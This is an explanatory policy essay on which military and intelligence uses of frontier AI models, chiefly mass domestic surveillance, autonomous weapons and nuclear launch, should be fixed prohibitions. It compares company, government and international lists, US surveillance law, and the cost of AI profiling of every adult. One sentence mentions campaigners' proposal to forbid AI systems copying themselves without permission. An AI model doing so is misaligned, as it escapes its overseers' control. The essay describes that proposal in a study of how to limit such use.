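# Which national security uses of frontier AI models should be bright lines

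## What makes a limit a bright line

Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use general-purpose AI models for work ranging from filling in travel forms to preparing air strikes. Governments, AI companies, campaigners and international bodies have proposed banning some of these uses outright. The most common proposals would ban mass surveillance of a country's own people, weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision, and AI control over nuclear launch. Supporters often call these limits "red lines". Lawyers use the term "bright line" for a prohibition that is fixed in advance and not weighed against the benefits case by case.

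A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became public in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which shuts a company out of defence contracts, and Anthropic sued. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a federal district judge had ruled the Pentagon's actions illegal by the end of August.

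### How the models reach soldiers and analysts

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Defence ministries value it mostly because it reads quickly. It can summarise an intelligence dossier, search imagery, draft a plan or write software. Some of the work is in cyber defence. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) mentions working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to help people who defend computer networks.

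Most American military users use frontier models through GenAI.mil, a web portal the Pentagon opened in December 2025. It began with Google's Gemini, and in August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and the Pentagon says ChatGPT is there for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Officials' counts of users differ. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quoted James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, who put the total at 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel, up from roughly 80,000 users of generative AI when the administration took office. The same week, Graham (2026) reported the higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Mazol also said the department would put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks and into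 special access programmes, which are even more restricted.

The other main route is through an intermediary. Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, supplies the Maven Smart System, which merges data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. Mazol says in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reported that wider licensing took effect on 1 October. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credits Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That number describes the whole system, of which a language model is one component, but court filings from June 2026 confirm that a government version of Grok ran inside Maven during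 the campaign.

A company that supplies its model through an intermediary may not know how the model is used, which makes a limit on use harder to enforce. By public accounts, Claude became the first large language model on classified systems in late 2024, when Anthropic offered it through a Palantir platform. In January 2026 American special forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with Claude's help. According to Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the raid had involved the company's technology.

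### Rules and standards

A town can set a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, or a standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that the two differ in when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers settle what a rule forbids before anyone acts, but they leave much of what a standard forbids for courts to decide afterwards. Kaplow argued that rules take more work to write, because somebody has to think through the cases beforehand, while standards take more work to apply, because every driver must guess what is allowed and every court must decide afresh. So a rule tends to be worth the effort when the same conduct comes up often, and a standard suits conduct that is rare and varied.

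The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, sets a standard. Weapons must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A ban on any weapon that fires without a person approving each target would be a rule.

A bright line is narrower than a rule in Kaplow's sense. A rule can be as intricate as a tax code, with many thresholds and exemptions, whereas under a bright line an act is either allowed or forbidden, with nothing to balance. Kaplow also assumes that someone will judge the act later, as courts do with traffic offences. A classified operation may never come before a court, and the people it harms may never learn that a model was involved. A standard can then become no more than the opinion of the official who wants to go ahead. This risk is a better reason for bright lines in national security than Kaplow's comparison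 of drafting costs, which might even favour a standard for a very rare act such as a nuclear launch.

### Why sharp limits hold better than gradual ones

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that when enemies who barely communicate manage to limit a war, the limits they find differ from the alternatives in kind, because a difference of degree gives the two sides no obvious point to settle on. Neither side used gas on the battlefields of the Second World War. A limit of "no gas" avoided the questions that "some gas" would have raised about how much, where and against whom. In Korea the belligerents could observe a limit of zero atomic weapons, but Schelling doubted that they could have settled on any limit of size or target. He also saw a reason to keep even an inconvenient limit, since once the parties break it they may not find another in time.

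In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) described how opponents of small nuclear weapons reasoned from "bright lines, slippery slopes, well defined boundaries", and sometimes compared a first small use to a recovering alcoholic's one little drink. On this reasoning, the limit restrains one's own side as much as the enemy, because an army that has used one such weapon will find the next easier to justify.

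Schelling's reasoning carries over only partly to AI. His parties were adversaries guessing at each other's intentions. Most proposed AI limits bind a government towards its own public or its own suppliers, and those parties can talk, sign contracts and go to court, so they need a conspicuous stopping place less than wartime enemies do. The uses to be limited are also harder to define. Gas is a distinct substance and an atomic explosion is unmistakable, but whether surveillance counts as "mass" is a matter of degree. A ban on mass surveillance may therefore sound as absolute as "no gas" but leave open how much is allowed, as "some gas" would.

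### The argument for a fixed prohibition, and its costs

The case for bright lines has three premises. First, some uses threaten harm so grave, or so hard to reverse, that no later correction makes up for it. Second, people who judge case by case, in secret and in a hurry, will get some of those cases wrong. Third, a sharp limit is easier to see and defend than a vague one. Where all three hold, a ban should work better than case-by-case judgment, even though the ban will sometimes be wrong.

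Both allowing a use and banning it can risk grave harm, though. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and that he objects to them because today's models are unreliable. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, a column at the legal site Lawfare, concludes that this is not an objection of principle. A ban based on unreliability, unlike one based on what a state may do to its own citizens, ought to lapse when the models become good enough. Somebody then has to judge when that is, which brings back the discretion that the ban was supposed to remove.

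The pace of the Iran campaign gives some support to the claim that judgment fails under pressure. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. Many staffs worked in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone looked at a given target, but it does show the pace at which people had to exercise "appropriate" judgment. One argument against fixed rules is that people who write them in advance know less than people on the spot. Rules for AI also describe systems that may look quite different within a year.

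Pressure weakens rules too. Schelling's example is John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, who wanted to end the taboo on nuclear weapons. Schelling warned that an official like Dulles may try to remove a barrier when little depends on it, so that it will not stand in the way later. A bright line at least forces such an official to attack it, whereas a standard can loosen without anyone deciding that it should.

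The premise about seeing and defending a limit is the weakest of the three for AI. It treats whether a rule is clearly worded and whether a breach is visible as one question. The two went together for gas and bombs, but a clearly worded rule on AI can still fail because nobody outside a classified network can see what its users type into a model.

Any fixed rule also forbids some harmless acts and permits some harmful ones. A driver can break the speed limit on an empty road and harm nobody, or keep to it in thick fog and kill someone. Schelling's history contains examples of the first error with more at stake. American arms controllers and energy analysts rejected a plan to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw them dismiss it without argument, because even "good" nuclear explosions would weaken the inhibition. He called the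 similar argument against the neutron bomb, a small weapon that kills mainly by radiation, "surely valid, whether or not it deserved to be decisive".

A limit's definition can exclude systems that raise many of the same concerns as those it covers. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems reportedly use AI to generate very long lists of targets for a human operator to approve. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American that they fall outside a strict definition of autonomous weapons, yet have automated much of what worries people about such weapons. A ban on mass surveillance can be too broad or too narrow, depending on how the phrase is read. Wittes points out that a literal reading would cover the cameras at the Pentagon's own doors, while a reading limited to communications would allow a giant DNA database.

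Every prohibition also raises the question of whether to allow exceptions in emergencies. Ambulances may exceed the speed limit, and the exemption does little damage because a siren is public, someone other than the driver licenses the vehicle, and the police can check the call afterwards. An agency that declares its own emergency in secret has none of these safeguards. Schelling raised this problem in *Arms and Influence*, in a passage that Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints: "Nuclears only when the situation is desperate? How desperate is that?" If the model's user decides how desperate is desperate enough, the bright line has become a standard. Defenders of a line can refuse all exceptions and accept that people may someday die as a result, or they can give the power to suspend it to a body that does not want to use the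 model.

### Five tests for a candidate

These arguments yield five questions to put to any use that someone proposes to forbid.

1. Gravity of the harm. How bad is the worst realistic outcome, and could anyone undo it?
2. Clarity of the definition. Could two people who disagree about the policy still agree on whether a particular act crosses the line? Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" work on interpreting the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans".
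3. Visibility of a breach. Who would notice, from what evidence, and how soon?
4. Availability of a sanction. What can the person who notices do about it? Withdrawing a model hurts little if a substitute is at hand. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, quotes Palantir's technology chief as saying that the change had no operational impact.
5. Cost of keeping the line when a rival does not. Stanley has called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach. He was answering calls to slow AI development, as Graham reported, but officials can say the same of any limit on use. The cost is partly a matter of choice: in the 1960s, Schelling notes, both NATO and the Soviet Union spent heavily on conventional forces so that they could fight without nuclear weapons.

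The tests measure different things, which a combined score would hide. Gravity is the reason to want a prohibition. Clarity, visibility and sanction affect whether the prohibition would hold, and the last test covers what would be lost by keeping it. An appalling use can still make a poor bright line if nobody can define or detect it. In that case, a standard with an outside judge, or a ban on a related act that is easier to recognise, may protect people better.

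### Who can draw the line

A supplier can write limits into its contract and usage policy and train its model to refuse requests that violate them. It can do this quickly, but the limits apply only to its own product, and the Pentagon disputes that a supplier should set limits beyond the law.

The executive can bind every agency under it, whichever model they buy, with an order or a directive, but the next president or defence secretary can rewrite that document alone. Legislatures act more slowly, but their limits are harder to remove. American surveillance law has both kinds of limit. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed, forbids targeting Americans or people believed to be in the United States. Executive Order 12333 separately restricts the collection of Americans' data.

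States can also bind one another by treaty or tacit understanding. Only such agreements can do much about a rival who ignores the line, but they are hard to enforce. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed chemical weapons in war, and the European belligerents of the Second World War had signed it. In Schelling's view, the Protocol gave them an agreement they could keep if they chose, but they held back from using gas because of the threat that the other side would use it too, not because they had signed.

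## Which uses have been put forward as forbidden

Anthropic's list of forbidden uses, the source of its dispute with the Pentagon, covers mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI agreed terms with the Pentagon for classified work on 27 February 2026. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI posted the next day, sets out three "red lines". Two match Anthropic's, and the third is high-stakes automated decisions, for which OpenAI gives the example of a "social credit" system.

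OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is looser than its published list of red lines. The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes", but the models may not direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, or make other high-stakes decisions that law or Pentagon policy reserves for a person. If a model revoked thousands of security clearances with no human review, it would cross the published red line, but it would breach this clause only if an existing rule required a person to approve each revocation.

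OpenAI and the Pentagon added firmer wording on surveillance to their contract on 2 March. OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its models. Those agencies do much of the government's electronic eavesdropping, and a later deal with them could have different terms. OpenAI interprets its contract as locking in the weapons and surveillance rules that were in force when it signed, so a laxer directive would not loosen the limits. However, in the clauses it published, only the reference to Directive 3000.09 includes a version date.

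### The American framework of 2024

The Biden administration wrote a much longer list. On 24 October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, on AI in national security, and his National Security Council released a companion document the same day. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) applied to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments that run national security systems. It barred them from using AI with the intent or purpose to:

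1. profile, target or track people solely because they exercise legal rights such as free speech, association and assembly;
2. unlawfully suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer;
3. unlawfully disadvantage people because of their race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, disability, sex, gender, gender identity or sexual orientation;
4. infer someone's emotional state from data about them, unless there is a lawful and justified reason, such as looking after the health of government staff who consent;
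5. work out a person's religion, race, ethnicity, politics, disability, gender identity or sexual orientation from biometric data alone, such as an image of the face;
6. estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike, unless the agency has rigorously tested the system and trained staff who are responsible for the estimates oversee it;
7. make the final decision on someone's immigration status, including asylum, or on their entry to the United States;
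8. circulate intelligence reports that rest solely on AI output without warning the reader of that;
9. remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Liang (2024) noted in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* that agencies could not get a waiver for any of the nine listed uses. Even so, most of the entries were weaker than bright lines. Those on speech and discrimination covered only unlawful acts, so they added little to existing law beyond a reminder that it applies to AI. Agencies could use AI for casualty estimates if they met the conditions on testing and oversight, and they could circulate reports based wholly on AI output if they labelled them.

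The word "solely" leaves another gap. Tracking people because they had joined a march would have broken the first rule, but an agency that tracked only marchers who had also travelled abroad could have argued that it had a second reason. The immigration and nuclear entries come closest to bright lines, though an official who approved every immigration recommendation without reading it could still have claimed to comply.

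The framework omitted two of the three best-known candidates, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09. Its first entry covered surveillance only when it singled people out for exercising a right, so it would not have barred an agency from collecting everyone's location records, whatever their opinions.

A second list, below the prohibitions, covered "high-impact" uses, among them tracking people in real time by biometrics alone and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. An agency had to weigh the expected benefits of such a use against its risks, and drop the use if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks that remained. A bright line rules out this kind of balancing. An agency could also seek an annual waiver from the safeguards, for instance if they would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations.

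The framework gave nobody a right to sue. The deputies committee of the National Security Council could revise it without going to Congress. According to Liang, Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union complained at the time that the administration's approach lacked transparency and independent oversight.

### What replaced the framework

President Trump ended these rules on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but Biden's officials had written the framework to carry out a section of the older memorandum, so the framework was rescinded too.

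The memorandum now replaces the nine entries with one sentence, which bars national security agencies from developing or using American AI to censor free speech, "embed ideological bias", or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. The surveillance clause therefore forbids only what other rules already forbid. The clauses on censorship and bias have no such qualifier, which might make them stricter than existing law. But the memorandum defines neither term, although it defines eleven others, so officials who disagreed about what counts as "ideological bias" could hardly settle the matter by reading it. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. Like the framework, the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

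The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives agencies little idea of how to protect rights in practice. It also objected to the phrase "American citizens" in the passages on privacy, because constitutional and privacy protections extend to many noncitizens. The memorandum separately requires agencies to respect the Constitution, so the phrase probably does not strip anyone of a right, but it could affect whom agencies consider when they write their own rules.

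More detail may exist out of public view. Among other documents, the memorandum ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. By early December, no public report had surfaced that either had been issued. The annex may well exist anyway, since the government would have no reason to announce a secret document.

Public instructions require the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and the White House budget office to write the governance policy, with requirements on implementation and reporting. They should keep it as close as is "appropriate" to the rules for civilian agencies, such as the budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. Those rules require safeguards for high-impact uses and let agencies waive the safeguards, but they don't list any forbidden uses. A policy on that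 model would restore something like the framework's second tier, but not the framework's prohibitions. Meanwhile, some of the old limits may survive inside individual agencies, because NSPM-11 tells agencies to revise their own policies after the new guidance appears.

### Campaigners and groups of states

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal that more than 200 prominent people backed at its launch in September 2025, asks governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its organisers suggest examples, though the appeal itself does not specify what to prohibit. The examples include AI control of nuclear launch, lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, social scoring, and systems that pass themselves off as human. The organisers also suggest prohibiting some AI behaviours regardless of who runs the system, such as copying itself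 without permission or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. The Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law, also discussed what to prohibit in 2025 and divided the question into seven domains, but neither initiative is binding on governments.

States had already accepted part of this in 2021, when all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Members then included China but not the United States. The recommendation has no enforcement mechanism and doesn't define mass surveillance, which helps explain why so many governments accepted it. In October 2024, in a speech that Liang reported, Biden's national security adviser Jake Sullivan warned that Chinese digital infrastructure could enable mass surveillance.

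More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The declaration bans no uses, but endorsing states agree to test their systems, train the people who operate them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications, and keep the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. An early draft from February 2023 included human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the version that states endorsed that November left it out. The 2024 framework required American military AI to follow the declaration, but NSPM-11 does not mention it.

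China has not endorsed the declaration. In 2022 it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its definition was so narrow that few weapons anyone plans to build would qualify. Among other traits, they would have to be lethal and impossible to stop once started. Beijing has gone further on nuclear weapons. Liang notes that Xi Jinping and Biden affirmed the human-in-the-loop principle when they met in Lima in November 2024.

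Britain endorsed the declaration. Its own policy, also from 2022, sets a standard requiring "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Britain joined France and the United States that year in a firmer pledge to keep humans in control of decisions on the use of nuclear weapons.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the only list here that a legislature has enacted as binding law. It bans social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and biometric systems that sort people by race, religion or political opinion, among other practices. However, Article 2 exempts systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. The lawmakers reasoned that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state and that the law of war is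 better suited to regulating military systems.

The word "exclusively" matters for frontier models because companies sell them to both civilian and military customers. A company that offers one product to both hospitals and armies must comply with the Act, but the army may still use that product for military purposes in ways the Act would forbid elsewhere. The exclusion doesn't cover police forces, so a system built for an army comes under the Act if the police use it.

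From 2024 until June 2026, the American framework was stricter than the EU's AI Act in one respect. It barred intelligence agencies from inferring a person's religion from biometrics alone, while the AI Act left European agencies to be governed by national laws and human rights treaties. The European Parliament called in 2018 for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but its resolution does not bind member states.

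### How the lists compare

| Issuer and document | Date | Uses named | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, two limits | Public dispute in early 2026 | Mass domestic surveillance; fully autonomous weapons | Company policy, which the Pentagon refused to accept | Palantir's technology chief says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI |
| OpenAI, three limits | February 2026, amended in March | Mass domestic surveillance; directing autonomous weapons; high-stakes automated decisions | Contract, in looser wording than the list | No public sign of a change |
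| White House, framework under National Security Memorandum 25 | October 2024 | The nine uses set out above | Bound agencies, with no right to sue | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| White House, NSPM-11 | June 2026 | Censorship; ideological bias; unauthorised or unlawful surveillance | Binds agencies, with no right to sue | In force |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | September 2025 | Examples include nuclear launch, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, social scoring and impersonating humans | None | Appeal with a deadline at the end of 2026 |
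| Athens Roundtable | 2025 | Seven domains | None | Conference discussion |
| UNESCO recommendation | November 2021 | Social scoring; mass surveillance | Not binding | Stands |
| Political Declaration | November 2023 | None; sets good practice | Not binding | No expiry date |
| China, proposal on weapons | 2022 | A narrow class of autonomous weapons | Proposal to other states | Not a treaty |
| Britain, France and the United States, nuclear pledge | 2022 | Nuclear decisions without human control | Not binding | No expiry date |
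| Biden and Xi, nuclear statement | November 2024 | Nuclear decisions without human control | Not binding | Not a treaty |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Social scoring, some emotion recognition and biometric sorting, among others | Law with fines | In force, but excludes military and national security use |

A ban on mass surveillance has the broadest support, with backing from both companies, the campaigners and UNESCO's members. The White House forbids only unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. Bans on autonomous weapons are proposed nearly as often, but they differ in scope. Anthropic objects to "fully" autonomous weapons and OpenAI objects to using a model to direct autonomous weapons, while China's proposal would leave most autonomous weapons legal. A government could therefore accept one of these bans and still do what another forbids.

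Neither company names nuclear launch, though OpenAI's limit on high-stakes decisions might cover it. Governments have been more willing to name it. A likely reason is that they give up little by doing so, since no leader of a nuclear state has shown any wish to hand the launch decision to a machine. Limits on surveillance and weapons, however, rule out uses that security agencies may want. Governments' agreement on the nuclear limit is therefore weak evidence that they would accept the other two.

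OpenAI, the Global Call, UNESCO and the EU all name social scoring, though it gets less attention in the American dispute. Other uses appear on only one list. Ideological bias appears only in NSPM-11. Only the campaigners would forbid AI from posing as a human, which would stop an intelligence agency from using a model to run fake online personas. The 2024 framework was the only one to cover casualty estimates, final immigration decisions and unlabelled intelligence reports, and no list now in force includes them.

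The casualty rule is probably the most serious loss. Automated estimates of who else is in a targeted building are obviously useful to a staff that works through hundreds of targets a day. NSPM-11 keeps a general duty to test AI systems, but it no longer requires trained people to oversee the system that makes these estimates and be responsible for them.

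## Mass surveillance of a country's own people

"Mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in American law. Campaigners often use the phrase, but Wittes notes that it matches no category in the statutes. Congress and the courts sort surveillance by how an agency gets information, whether the person is American, where that person is, and why the agency wants to know. Courts seldom decide a case by the number of people affected. Wittes knows of no law that stops an agency from filming a city's traffic from the air, but tapping one person's phone without a warrant can be illegal.

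### What the law covers

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to make a search reasonable. Courts decide what counts as a search by asking whether officials intruded on something a person could reasonably expect to keep private. For decades they held that people lose that expectation in records they share with a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for the location records that phone companies keep.

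The U.S. Supreme Court widened the exception on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had used a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to hand over data on every phone within 150 metres of a credit union around the time of the crime. Google's records located a phone to within about 20 metres, roughly every two minutes. The justices held that obtaining such records is a search even when they cover only a short period. They rejected the government's argument that Okello Chatrie, whom police identified this way, had given up his privacy by switching on Google's location service.

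*Chatrie* began with a warrant, not a sale, so it probably leaves open whether an agency may buy the same kind of records. The law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026), quotes the Court's finding that police intruded when they "demand[ed] the information". Government lawyers can argue that an agency buying records demands nothing, since the broker sells willingly. Privacy lawyers can answer that the Court found the protected interest in the records themselves, so how an agency gets them shouldn't matter. Lower courts will have to resolve this and other questions, a point also made in ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026).

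The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, governs spying for foreign intelligence. To wiretap someone, officials generally have to show a special court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, relaxed this requirement for foreigners abroad. The court approves a set of procedures for up to a year, and the agencies then choose targets without a separate order for each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) on the community news site anoni.net.

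These databases include Americans' calls and messages to foreign targets. The FBI can search them for an American's communications without a warrant. By official counts, it made 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. A frontier model could make these counts less informative. If an analyst asks a model to summarise everything a foreign target received, the summary may include what an American wrote, even though nobody typed in the American's name. The FBI might not count that as a search for an American's data.

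### Section 702 after its lapse

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. Some Republicans had refused to extend it without a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' data, and Democrats objected to Bill Pulte, President Trump's temporary choice to lead the intelligence agencies. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reports that 19 House Republicans joined all but seven Democrats in voting down a short extension on 11 June. Trump then said he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill.

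Collection has continued anyway, because orders the court had already approved remain in force until they expire. The last day is 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Roll Call reported in July that nobody had yet tested this arrangement in court. But the Congressional Research Service notes that when an earlier surveillance law expired in 2008, the intelligence court ruled that similar wording kept the old directives in force.

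Supporters want to renew Section 702 before the new Congress sits in January. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that a Republican senator plans to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act now because he expects "a very different 702" if members wait. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose renewal without major reforms. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

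If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need an individual court order for each target again. In a letter of 6 June, Republican committee chairs Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. The limits would then depend on the White House rather than on laws passed by Congress.

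Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, already plays part of this role. It governs intelligence collection outside FISA, much of it abroad. It restricts collection on Americans, but under procedures that the executive branch writes for itself.

### Data the government can buy

None of these laws clearly stops an agency from buying information. Phone apps, shops and advertisers gather records of where people go and what they buy, and data brokers sell these records. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act limits what phone and internet companies may give the police without a warrant or other legal process. Police can get round this limit by paying a broker for data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. California's privacy regulator, the CPPA (2026), calls this the "data broker loophole" in a presentation and estimates that federal agencies spend hundreds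 of millions, possibly billions, of dollars a year on such data.

The FBI's director confirmed at a congressional hearing in March 2026 that the bureau buys such data, and Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026) reports that the purchases include location records. The intelligence agencies also buy data, and a working group set up by the Director of National Intelligence warned that nobody in those agencies knew precisely what they had bought or how they used it, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute that campaigns against the practice.

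The intelligence agencies have since become somewhat more open. A policy tracker, *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data* (2026), describes an internal policy, last amended in February 2025, that requires them to assess, approve, protect and report their purchases of sensitive data. In September 2026 the director's office published its first report with statistics on how much of this data the agencies buy. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, argues that Congress should require the same of federal law enforcement, which publishes nothing comparable.

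Several bills would go further and ban purchases. According to the Brennan Center, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would apply to both law enforcement and intelligence agencies. EPIC (2026) was still urging senators to advance it in August. The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026 has a part with the same name, but in the House text published by the U.S. Congress, the heading of the section on purchases refers only to federal law enforcement. If the section is as narrow as its heading, the Pentagon could continue its purchases.

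The Senate version of the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* would also renew Section 702 until April 2030, with more warrants and audits. That bill and a House bill with similar limits on purchases, the *Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act of 2026*, went to committee with no votes scheduled. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that Congress has not passed by the time the current session ends in early January.

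### What a model adds to lawful records

Anthropic bases its case for a limit largely on purchased data. It argues that the law permits some mass surveillance only because legislators have not caught up with what AI can do. Combining records that each reveal little can reveal a great deal about a person, and a model can do this with everyone's records at once.

Suppose an agency holds a broker's file of phone locations with no names attached. One phone is at the same address at night, and a property register links that address to a woman. The phone is also at a clinic twice in a month and at a union office every Thursday. A purchase record and a few public posts add more details about her. The agency now knows about her health and her politics, though it may not have needed a warrant for any of the data.

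Analysts could do all of this before frontier models existed, and data brokers have matched records to people for years. But with ordinary software, somebody must decide beforehand which databases to connect and what pattern to look for. A language model can read posts, scanned forms and badly labelled tables, and can answer questions that no programmer planned for. This is a change of degree, but it is a large one. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could use against Americans.

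Existing law deals poorly with this harm because it mainly regulates how records are acquired. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court was concerned about records that expose "the whole of" a person's movements, but those records came from one source and the police had to request them. If an agency legally obtained each of a hundred records about a person, the Fourth Amendment, as courts usually apply it, gives that person little protection against an analyst who reads them together.

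### The price of reading everyone's file

The United States has about 270 million adults. Suppose an agency gives a model 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of records on each of them, or about 7,500 words. That comes to 2.7 trillion tokens, which would cost $2.7 million at $1 per million tokens.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $1.25 per million tokens that the model read and $10 per million that it wrote. At those rates, the reading would cost about $3.4 million, and a 500-token summary of each person would add $1.35 million. Even with a model ten times as expensive, the total would be under $50 million, a small sum for intelligence agencies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year.

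People would need far longer. Skimming each file for ten minutes would take 45 million hours, or a year's work for about 22,500 full-time analysts. At $50 an hour, this would cost $2.25 billion. A rich state could pay that, but the agency would also have to recruit more than 20,000 people to read their neighbours' files, and any of them might refuse or tell a journalist. An agency using a model would need far fewer people, so it would face much less risk of refusals and leaks.

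The estimate depends heavily on how much raw data the model reads. A phone that records its position every two minutes produces 720 entries a day. At 20 tokens per entry, one day's movements would exceed the size of the file. A year of raw entries for every adult would come to roughly 1.4 quadrillion tokens and cost about $1.8 billion to read at GPT-5's launch price. In practice, ordinary software would first reduce the coordinates to a list of places and times, so the lower estimate is more realistic for an agency that prepares its data. The calculation excludes the cost of the records themselves, which may well exceed the cost of reading them.

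### Testing the definitions

A usable ban has to separate this kind of profiling from work that few people would want to stop. Wittes gives examples of such work that a literal ban on mass surveillance would cover. Cameras at the Pentagon's doors match visitors' faces against pictures of known terrorists. Health officials study vaccination patterns across the population. Officers planning an air strike may want to analyse data on where nearby Americans live, and banning that analysis could get those Americans killed.

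The easiest repair, forbidding only unlawful surveillance, adds nothing to a contract that already limits the Pentagon to lawful uses. Wittes also considers allowing surveillance of communications only where Congress has specifically authorised it. This would let a model work on Section 702 material but not on material collected under Executive Order 12333. He rejects the idea, partly because the order has its own restrictions on collecting Americans' data and partly because FISA mostly covers communications, so the limit would not cover satellite images, bank transactions or medical records.

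Wittes proposes forbidding a model from helping to acquire bulk data on Americans covertly, without a warrant or other legal process. The ban would cover every kind of data and apply even where the acquisition is legal. The model could still analyze data it would have been forbidden to help acquire. Courts sometimes exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally, but Wittes sees no reason for a model to do the same. He wants the company to leave the government's handling of lawfully acquired data alone.

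However, a frontier model adds most in analysis. An agency can buy location records from a broker without AI, but it needs a model to make sense of the records of 270 million people. Under this proposal, the agency could buy the data through its purchasing office and then give it to a model, which is exactly what Anthropic fears. Wittes's line would still matter in hacking, his own example of acquisition, where a model could break into a hospital network and copy its files.

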